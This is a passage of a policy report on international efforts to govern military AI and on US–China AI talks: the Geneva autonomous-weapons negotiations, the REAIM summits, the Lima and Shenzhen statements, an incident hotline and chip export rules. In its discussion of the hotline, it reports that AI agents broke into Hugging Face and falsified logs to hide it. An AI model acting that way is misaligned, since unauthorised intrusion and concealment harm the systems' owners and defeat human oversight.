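The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2021 Russia, the United States and other countries resisted binding rules, and the convention's review conference sent the subject back to the experts, as Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported. In 2023 the parties asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This allowed governments that wanted a treaty to work on the same draft as those that wanted guidelines.

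The chairman, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft in 2024 and revised it as the talks went on. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still meets the definition if a person has set the type of target beforehand.

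The draft prohibited some systems and regulated the rest. It barred states from using a system if they could not anticipate and limit its effects as the law of armed conflict requires. For other systems, it required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States could, for example, limit the types of target and the area and duration of an operation, and make sure that someone could deactivate the system in time. The draft also required states to test their weapons, train their operators and investigate incidents.

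The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Before the adoption, In den Bosch stated for the record how delegations should read the definition, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It covers a system that chooses its own targets within a category, but apparently not one that attacks a particular formation soldiers have selected.

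### What the last week removed

The December draft had told states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that could not comply with the law. In den Bosch deleted this paragraph the day before the group finished. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" might weaken states' existing obligations.

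The wording on human control also changed, to "control and human judgment". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the United States had objected to the longer phrase in 2025 because it was new and governments would interpret it differently. American policy has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" since 2012. The final wording kept "human judgment" and also "control", the term other countries wanted.

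A provision on weapons that change their own mission parameters seems to have been dropped in the last few hours of the talks. Turkey was still commenting on it that afternoon, but a week later France listed the subject among those missing from the report. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained of "fundamental changes" that a few delegations had brought at the last minute, but did not name them.

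The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2026) had wanted the group to add a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people, but it did not get one. The definition was still a gain. American diplomats said that agreement on a definition had "long eluded us", and they praised the group for explaining how human judgment and control relate.

### The review conference of November 2026

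The report went to the convention's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. The experts had recommended that the conference endorse their elements and decide on their future work. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules at once. The month before, 163 states had voted in a General Assembly committee for negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

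Russia argued that existing law was enough and that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control. The United States proposed drafting voluntary guidelines over five years, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, which cites the broadcaster NPR. China said only that it wanted a mandate everyone could accept. Its position had also been unclear in 2018, when it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing or producing them, according to Time's *Could China Develop Killer Robots in the Near Future?* China's position paper that year defined the weapons so narrowly, as systems that nobody could switch off and that evolved by themselves, that a ban might have covered almost nothing.

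On the first morning Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, join the debate. This held up the agenda, and delegates spent much of the week in closed informal meetings. On the last night a group of fifteen negotiated on a staircase, according to *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, a report by the news agency AFP carried by Head Topics. A draft that AFP saw would have launched negotiations on a protocol that mostly restated existing law. One diplomat said a single delegation was actively opposing negotiations.

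The conference ended early on 21 November without adopting that plan. It gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and told them to recommend its legal form, possibly a binding protocol, in 2028. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes this mandate but doesn't mention any endorsement of the September elements, so their formal standing is unclear, though the experts can still use them as a starting point.

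Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026), while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down" (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). It is at least more specific than the old one, because the experts now have an instrument to develop and a date for their recommendation. But the governments that wanted a treaty accepted almost the same ambiguity about the instrument's legal form as they had in 2023.

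Russia did most of the visible blocking, so other governments that opposed the talks may not have needed to block them openly. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told journalists that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries stood behind Russia. The American vote in October supports his suggestion, since the United States had opposed negotiations on binding rules before Russia disrupted the conference.

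### The REAIM summits and the American declaration

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) to discuss all military uses of AI, including intelligence analysis, logistics and decision support as well as weapons. Companies and researchers took part alongside governments, and no country could veto the result because each decided for itself whether to endorse it.

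The first REAIM summit, in The Hague in February 2023, ended with a call to action supported by about 60 countries, including the United States and China. They agreed that humans remain responsible for decisions made with AI and invited governments to develop national strategies. The Dutch hosts did not invite Russia.

In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed Blueprint for Action, which covered legal reviews, testing, training and human responsibility. The United States endorsed it, while China sent a delegation but did not endorse it. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a list of principles, and neither the United States nor China did. Delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some governments hesitate.

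Russia endorsed none of the three texts. In December 2024 it also voted against a General Assembly resolution on military AI sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea, so the lack of an invitation cannot fully explain its absence.

The United States launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, at the Hague summit. American officials wrote the first version, revised it after consulting other governments, and relaunched it in November 2023. More than 50 states eventually endorsed it, but China and Russia did not. The endorsing states say they will, among other things, review the legality of military AI, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, test systems throughout their life cycles, and keep the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves unexpectedly.

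The declaration is closer to a forum text with a single sponsor. It is not a private bargain, because the United States invited every government to join and had no agreement with the other decisive parties. The United States got principles that matched its existing policy, but the trade-off was that its two main military rivals made no commitment.

### Human control of nuclear weapons, agreed in Lima

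On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima during an Asia-Pacific summit and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the statement in nearly the same words. The two leaders also said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, but did not specify what this would require.

The idea of human control over nuclear weapons predated Lima. In a 2022 paper for a review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". American officials put this promise in the February 2023 version of their political declaration but removed it from the version other countries endorsed that November. Similar language returned in the Seoul blueprint,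 two months before Lima.

China therefore accepted in private a narrower version of a principle that it had not endorsed in Seoul. The Lima wording covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon. If an AI system concluded from radar data that missiles were on their way and gave a president six minutes to respond, the president would still make the decision, as the two leaders had promised, but would rely on the system for the information. The Seoul wording covers the actions that inform a decision, so it would require human control of the warning system as well.

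American diplomats had also pressed China directly. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to match the three Western powers' promise. The forums probably made only a small difference to the Lima statement. They gave the United States more places to repeat its wording, but it had the policy before the first REAIM summit and could raise it with China without a summit.

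### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, while delegates in Geneva were still arguing behind closed doors. The next day Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, described an agreement on military AI to the television channel CNBC. He used "SI", for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes three versions of the commitment from that interview:

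- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first covers every military decision, while the other two cover only major ones. Bessent did not say what makes an action major or what a human must do to be involved.

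China's account, published by the state news agency Xinhua and relayed by Global Times (2026), does not mention military decisions or an agreement about them. In it, Xi proposed that the two countries communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", a general principle that China had already stated in its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. Rediff (2026) presents both accounts but does not report a common text.

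The meeting appears to have produced no joint text. The American account rests on Bessent's interview, and neither Reuters nor Rediff quotes a White House readout that confirms it. Bessent's words "it says that both sides agree" might refer to a document, but people also describe oral understandings this way. He had just returned from the meeting, so his account is credible evidence that the presidents discussed the subject, but it is weaker evidence that Xi accepted any of the three formulas. After Lima, readers could compare two official accounts of the same promise, which they cannot do here.

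### The statements and the drafts compared

| Text | What it covers | Main terms defined | Checks on compliance | Who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva elements, 2026 | Lethal autonomous weapons | Yes | States review their own weapons | The convention's parties, by consensus; not legally binding |
| US-led declaration, 2023 | Military AI and autonomy | Yes, briefly | None from outside | More than 50 states, without China or Russia |
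| Seoul blueprint, 2024 | All military AI | No | None from outside | About 60 countries, including the United States but not China or Russia |
| Lima, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | None | The United States and China |
| Shenzhen, 2026 | "Any military decisions" or only "major" ones | No | None reported | Trump and Xi, by Bessent's account |

None of these texts lets one country inspect another's systems, and an inspection might not reveal much. A drone that needs its operator's permission to fire can look exactly like one that does not, and a software update can remove the requirement. Governments would also be reluctant to share the code. In September, Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the experts' report required anyone to disclose source code or training data. Unlike the leaders' statements, the Geneva elements at least specify what a government should examine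 in its own weapons.

The difference in definitions matters most for ordinary autonomous weapons. Suppose a commander sends twenty drones to destroy any radar they find in a certain area over the next hour, and the drones select and attack the radars without further human approval. Under the Geneva elements, these are lethal autonomous weapons, and the commander may use them only if they meet the conditions on human judgment, control and predictable effects. Under Bessent's third formula, the same attack is acceptable once a human orders it. If his first formula means that a person must take part in choosing each target, it would forbid the attack and go well beyond anything agreed in Geneva.

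The narrower reading is more likely. American policy does not require a human to approve every strike, and it would be strange for Washington to agree to such a rule with China in the same week that it resisted binding rules in Geneva. On that reading, the Shenzhen understanding would restrict very little, because few armies would start a major operation without a human decision.

### Whether the leaders bypassed the forums

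The leaders answered a narrower question in Lima than the forums were discussing. The Geneva group could not have settled it because its convention covers only conventional weapons. REAIM could raise it but had no way to get China's agreement. The statement therefore did not weaken either forum, although it left out Russia, which has the world's largest nuclear arsenal.

Shenzhen is harder to classify. Its subject overlaps with that of the Geneva talks, and the two presidents discussed it without those delegations. But Bessent used almost none of the terms the experts had spent three years defining, such as selecting and engaging a target, and his description of human involvement was looser than "control and human judgment". The presidents may have bypassed the experts' work, or they may have been discussing large operations without considering individual weapons.

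Under the displacement test, the Shenzhen meeting did not displace the Geneva forum, because there is no decisive text to compare with the experts' draft. The meeting also cannot explain why the United States opposed negotiations in October. It could still affect the talks in 2027 and 2028. American diplomats might cite it as proof that binding rules are unnecessary. Austria or Brazil might ask the two governments to write their leaders' words into the instrument.

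Even a detailed agreement between Trump and Xi would not have been enough to produce a protocol in November. Russia could have blocked the protocol in Geneva, and an agreement without Russia would not have covered one of the armies most likely to use autonomous weapons. Israel, Turkey, Ukraine and other countries can build armed drones without American or Chinese permission. An agreement on nuclear decisions can do some good with two members, but one on autonomous weapons probably needs more to work.

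## The US–China talks on AI, 2023–2026

The United States and China have most of the computing power for frontier AI and could settle much about it by themselves, whereas an agreement on autonomous weapons would also need Russia and several other military powers. So far they have settled little. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but did not resume talks until September 2026, as part of their trade negotiations. That month the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. When their leaders met again in November, the governments had not said publicly which incidents would call for a warning or who would respond to it.

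### One meeting in Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. The White House said the talks were meant to address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve safety. Neither government published a list of questions for the talks.

The officials met on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. They issued no joint statement and set no date for a second meeting. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said that they had objected sternly to American restrictions on China's AI industry, and that they wanted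 the UN to be the main channel for governing AI.

American restrictions on chips were the main obstacle to agreement in Geneva. China wanted advanced chips, but American officials had said before the meeting that their technology controls were not negotiable, so they had little to offer in return for information about Chinese laboratories. Six months later the two governments disagreed just as much about chips, yet Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on human control of nuclear decisions. Unlike the Geneva talks, that agreement dealt with a single question that they could answer in a sentence. The American officials who might have arranged another round left office when the president changed in January 2025.

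### Guardrails as a subject in Beijing

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. In its fact sheet, the White House announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and presented the results mainly as deals for American workers, farmers and industry. China did not confirm all of them. Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) notes that the White House claimed more than $17 billion a year in Chinese farm purchases, a figure that Beijing had not repeated.

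AI was a smaller subject on the agenda. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He had Anthropic's Mythos in mind and expected similar jumps in capability from Google and OpenAI. He doubted that the two countries would be talking if China were ahead. A commentary from Shanghai's Fudan University (2026) credited the summit with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue".

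American interest in talks therefore predates the summer's best-known accident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The accident probably affected the form of the talks more than American interest in holding them. An agent that breaks into other people's computers is a good reason to have a hotline, which a general discussion of guardrails does not require.

### The September agreement

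On 20 September, Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade negotiations, agreed to a formal AI dialogue. Bessent told CNBC that the dialogue would include an emergency line and that he wanted protocols for dangers such as rogue agents and non-state groups (*貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, from the Hong Kong outlet now財經). Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry announced that the first session had already taken place as part of the eighth round of trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The ministry later added only that the two teams had exchanged views on risks and benefits.

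Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. Before the visit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The agreement was compatible with that position, since a government can promise to report accidents without slowing its companies down.

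The White House published its version late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese government followed on Saturday. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They agreed "on the establishment" of it |
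| Purpose | Views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | Views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The names differ because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports, but continued to use its own term.

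The two texts very probably cover the same systems, though neither defines them. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, even in regulations on chips. The difference would matter if the term meant only systems far more capable than today's, because the Hugging Face agents would then fall outside the channel.

Both governments referred to the talks planned for November as the "next" exchange, which fits the Chinese account of a session in September, though some newspapers called the November talks the first.

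### Whether the November exchange took place

Bessent set out his agenda for the next round on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the channel was working.

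The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported that both governments had confirmed 27 November as the date for the talks and that their teams were still working out the participants and topics. It is unclear whether they met that day or agreed on anything new by early December. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, with Bessent present. That might satisfy the American promise of an exchange "by November", but this would be a generous reading because talks between presidents don't replace talks between people who test models.

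### The reported guardrails

On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders had agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, but it did not list any. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described the same day quite differently.

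Trump came closer to confirming the story on 20 November. "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails," he told reporters, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not say what the guardrails would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that he had also told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulations.

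The Chinese government's readout of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The readout's main passage on AI, quoted in *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* by the Romanian outlet HotNews.ro, contains only Xi's proposal to coordinate against the risks. The American government had not published a readout when The Straits Times wrote its report.

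Bessent said on 20 November that the presidents had agreed on one rule, human involvement in military decisions, AsiaOne reported. Beyond that, they appear to have agreed to look for common rules but not yet settled any. The word "minimum" is the least reliable part of the claim because it implies that someone had already decided how far the rules would go. Trump's announcement is still a change from September, when he wanted to leave AI alone, but he has changed his position quickly before and could do so again.

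### What the channel still lacks

Bessent has said that the channel is for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that neither the incidents nor the notifications had been defined. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Specialists interviewed by VOA have suggested some answers.

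| Question | Public answer from the governments | Outside suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Which incidents trigger a notice? | "Serious" ones | Unauthorised access by an AI agent (Paul Triolo); serious physical or economic harm (Kyle Chan) |
| Who sends and answers it? | None | Technical staff at a safety institute or a new regulator (Triolo) |
| When do the leaders get involved? | None | When an incident affects nuclear command or similarly critical systems (Melanie Sisson) |
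| What does each side disclose? | None | No formula, but the channel will last only if both protect sensitive information (Triolo) |
| When does it start? | No date | None |

Triolo, a technology policy consultant, and Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, set quite different thresholds for when one government should warn the other about an incident. If an American company's agent entered a Chinese university's network, copied some files and did no damage, Washington should warn Beijing under Triolo's standard but might not have to under Chan's, whose example of a reportable incident is an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's lower threshold would give both sides more practice using the channel, but it would also require them to admit more of their companies' security failures to a rival.

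The warning might also come late. The Hugging Face agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, and OpenAI says it found only on 20 July that they had probably carried out the attack of 11 to 13 July. If the target had been Chinese, the Chinese authorities would have had a week to investigate an attack from American computers before anyone in the United States could tell them it was an accident, and they might not have believed it. Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents during research from deliberate attacks, but the two can look identical to the victim. To show that an attack was an accident, a government would have to hand over logs or other evidence from the company, which could reveal how the company's models work.

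Triolo says that before the two governments could warn each other of serious AI incidents, each would need a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report them. They would then have to agree on a threshold for passing a report on.

The United States has parts of such a system. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation employs people who could judge a technical report, and California and New York have passed laws on incident reporting. But no federal law entitles the Treasury, which runs the dialogue, to prompt notice of an incident. Bessent has said that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face attack, but he would depend on that management to tell him about another one.

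### Trade and AI at the same table

In Geneva the two sides had discussed AI separately from everything else. The dialogue of 2026 belongs to the China–US economic and trade consultation mechanism, and the Chinese Commerce Ministry counts the agreement on AI among the results of the trade round (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). The same negotiators were dealing with several other subjects:

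- Each country was to lower tariffs on $30 billion of the other's non-sensitive goods.
- China was to buy more American farm products.
- The United States wanted normal shipments of rare earths, a group of metals needed for magnets and electronics that come mostly from China.
- The trade truce, due to expire on 10 November, needed an extension, and the two sides gave it two more months.

The clearest case of issue linkage in these talks concerns trade rather than AI. According to VOA, Beijing has made larger farm purchases depend on the tariff cuts. Neither government has described a similar exchange for the incident channel, which required so little of both sides that neither may have needed a concession in return.

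Combining the AI talks with trade talks helped in a more practical way. Bessent and He were already meeting regularly, had their presidents' confidence and could add a subject without creating a new delegation. Unlike the officials at the Geneva talks, they also had other results to announce, so they could justify another meeting without a breakthrough on AI.

However, the arrangement has made the AI dialogue dependent on the truce. *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), from the Greek site InfoCom, describes the dialogue and the channel as separate provisions in the White House's list, so the channel could survive a collapse in the trade talks. But the two governments have named nobody else to run the channel. If they let the truce lapse in January and He and Bessent stop meeting, the AI dialogue will lose both of its leaders.

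### The chip rule of 16 November

The United States kept its most advanced chips out of the negotiations. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed an interim rule that further restricted China's access to them. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Bessent was therefore leading the AI talks with China while his department, the Treasury, helped write the new restrictions.

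The rule mainly covers rented computing power. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been able to use them over the internet, in data centres in other countries. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or any other place under an American arms embargo.

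The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200, the best chip China can buy under licence, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them.

A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a risk that buyers there will divert them. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved companies.

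Suppose a Malaysian company owns 2,000 H200s and rents them to local banks. If it wants more chips, its supplier now has to apply to the US government, even though no Chinese customer is involved. The company also needs US permission to rent 800 of its existing chips to a Chinese company, because the rule covers chips already installed. Malaysia did not take part in the US–China talks. It can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

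The rule also withdrew the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which had required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Most countries are therefore formally better off, but BIS had already announced that it would not enforce the Biden rule, so in practice the six countries probably face more paperwork and uncertainty.

The United States took these steps alone, not as part of a bargain with China, and third countries bore some of the burden because the two governments had not agreed about chips. In 2015 American officials had shelved sanctions just before Xi's visit and got a promise on cyber theft. This time they imposed the restrictions before the meeting, which went ahead anyway.

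China had reasons to tolerate that. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg in comments carried by The Straits Times that Trump was Xi's "best option" for stopping further export controls. Within Trump's cabinet, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was more willing than Bessent to sell chips. China could also retaliate later. Its Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures that week, and China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire before the end of the month.

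### Whether others would follow the two powers

Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that strict regulation of frontier AI would need cooperation between the United States and China. He doesn't trust the Chinese government and wants to prevent it from dominating the technology. His argument is close to the ten-party illustration, in which neither of the two large parties gains by holding back alone.

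*共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary in China Economic Net, claims that US and Chinese policies shape AI governance everywhere, so a successful dialogue between the two countries would be an example for the rest of the world. Guo Jiakun, who speaks for China's foreign ministry, also saw the dialogue as a route to worldwide rules but wanted the UN to have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

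Bessent also expects others to follow, but he said in May that the United States would put its own best practices and values into the guardrails "and then roll those out to the world". Beijing is unlikely to see itself as a junior partner in that plan. Each government may want a bilateral deal first because it expects to write the terms.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may already be nearly as much as the relationship allows. In his view, the United States leads, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A government in that position has little reason to accept limits that would preserve its rival's lead. Bargaining without the UN, the summits or other governments does not solve this problem, because they did not cause it.

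Triolo's objection is more practical. The two presidents can announce a channel quickly, but it will do little good until companies have a duty to report and officials have a threshold for using it and a contact to call. The problem is easy to overstate, since some of the necessary staff already work in testing institutes and the governments could soon appoint a contact point. Deciding what a company must report, and what a rival may then learn, will take longer.

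Other specialists set a lower standard for success. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic short-term goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought a small agreement could support later ones. By that standard, the September session counts as progress. It does not yet support the claim that others will follow, because the two governments have published nothing for others to adopt.

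### What the talks took from the forums

The AI summits in Bletchley and Seoul had covered most of Bessent's topics, including rogue agents, cyberattacks and testing before release. They had also led the United States to set up the institute that could now supply experts for the talks.

The overlap does not prove that the negotiators borrowed from the summits. AI companies and researchers discuss the same dangers constantly, and the Hugging Face attack would have put rogue agents on the agenda even without the summits. The summits probably made the subjects more familiar to officials in both countries, but the September texts contain no distinctive wording from Bletchley or Seoul.

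They also leave out the parts of the earlier work that would be most useful for a hotline. Ministers in Seoul had planned to set thresholds for severe risks. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published definitions of AI incidents and hazards in 2024 and a common framework for reporting them in 2025. China is not an OECD member and did not sign the Seoul text, so its negotiators may not want to start from either. The UN's scientific panel avoids this problem because its members come from every region, but neither government gave it a role.

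The talks also left out help for countries with little computing power of their own, which had become a central subject at the larger summits. The term "benefits" could include such help, but the only published details concern risks to the two countries themselves.

The US–China cyber agreement of 2015 is a closer precedent for the incident channel than the usual comparison, the US–Soviet hotline of 1963. The 2015 agreement also combined a ministerial dialogue with a hotline, and the dialogue lapsed under the next American president. Unlike the incident channel's negotiators, those in 1963 specified the circuits, the route and the two ends of the line.

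## When forums keep their influence: the cases compared

Forums changed the terms of an agreement mainly when the decisive parties needed something that other participants were reluctant to give. Getting a draft early and denying any single member a veto both seem to help, though each has exceptions. Having a technical task has helped forums survive more than it has changed what the decisive parties do. When a technology spreads, outsiders sometimes gain leverage, but more governments also become able to refuse.

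### The eight cases side by side

Nuclear arms control takes up two rows because the same committee had opposite results.

| Case | Decisive parties | Who wrote the main text | What the forum changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: test ban, 1963 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | The same three | Nothing | Displacement |
| Nuclear: Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The two superpowers, and states able to build a bomb | The two superpowers | Peaceful uses, disarmament, duration, reviews | Amendment |
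| Australia, 1983–85 | Government, unions and, on steel, BHP | Labor and the ACTU on wages; Jones's department on technology | April summit: wage and price terms. Technology conference: only a draft strategy | Amendment on wages; no decisive text on technology |
| Internet, 2003–2016 | United States | A few delegations in Tunis; ICANN's community in 2014–16 | Details in Tunis; later, most of the handover plan | American refusal, then forum drafting within American limits |
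| Cyber espionage, 2015 | United States, China | American officials, then both governments | Nothing of substance | Displacement of the G20 |
| AI summits, 2023–26 | United States, China, leading companies | Host governments; companies and two hosts for the Seoul commitments | Declarations, but not the companies' commitments | Displacement on company commitments only |
| US government and AI companies, 2023–26 | Federal government, leading companies | White House and companies | Nothing | No forum text to displace; some preparation for state laws |
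| Military AI, 2023–26 | United States, China, Russia, other makers of armed drones | Geneva chairman; two governments in Lima | The Geneva text was the forum's own | No displacement; no binding rules |
| US–China AI talks, 2023–26 | United States, China | The two governments | Nothing visible | Too little text to judge |

Most of the evidence on how forums amend proposals comes from the older cases. The recent AI cases show how forums lose a subject or fail to settle it, but few of them involve a decisive party that brought a detailed text to a forum and then had to change it.

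### Whether the decisive parties need others

The Non-Proliferation Treaty fits this condition best. The superpowers wanted dozens of countries to give up nuclear weapons for good and offered them concessions in return. Australia's April summit also fits, because Labor and the unions wanted employers to accept their wages agreement and made concessions on prices and pay. In 2014 the US government needed engineers and address registries to run the domain name system after it left, and it accepted accountability rules it had not asked for.

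The condition also explains several cases in which the forum changed nothing. Three governments could stop their own atmospheric tests, and two could promise not to steal each other's trade secrets or let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They welcomed other signatures but did not have to make concessions to get them.

The cases of autonomous weapons and Australian industrial research fit this pattern badly. A useful rule on armed drones would need the cooperation of many armies, and the research strategy needed that of thousands of firms, yet neither forum secured a binding commitment. In Geneva, the United States and Russia opposed binding rules, so they had no reason to offer concessions to get others to join. In Canberra, the government wanted companies to do more research, but the conference delegates could not commit them to it. Needing many parties' cooperation therefore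 helps a forum only if the decisive parties want an agreement and the participants can deliver what those parties need.

### Timing: Copenhagen and Paris

A forum needs time to work on a private deal, but more time does not always give it more influence. Labor and the ACTU concluded the Accord two months before the April summit, and the superpowers submitted their non-proliferation drafts almost ten months before the General Assembly voted. Both forums changed the terms. The Geneva committee had the draft test ban for eleven months, but its non-nuclear members contributed nothing to it. Delegates in Tunis improved a half-page text in about a day and a half.

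The UN climate conferences in Copenhagen in 2009 and Paris in 2015 allow a closer comparison, because nearly the same governments negotiated at both under the same convention.

#### Copenhagen

Two working groups had spent two years preparing for the December 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, and by June one of their drafts was nearly 200 pages long. On 18 December, the last scheduled day, Barack Obama closed a deal with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa, according to C2ES's *15th Session of the Conference of the Parties*. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009*, a wider group of 25 to 30 countries had negotiated the text, known as the Copenhagen Accord, without basing it on the working groups' drafts.

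The other delegations learned about the deal from the news. The closing session opened at 3 a.m. on Saturday, and the Danish prime minister gave them an hour to read the text. Venezuela, Bolivia, Nicaragua, Sudan and a few others refused to accept it. The parties had never agreed on a voting rule, so these countries could block its adoption. Overnight talks led by the UN Secretary-General produced a compromise in which the conference "took note" of the Accord and left each country to decide whether to join.

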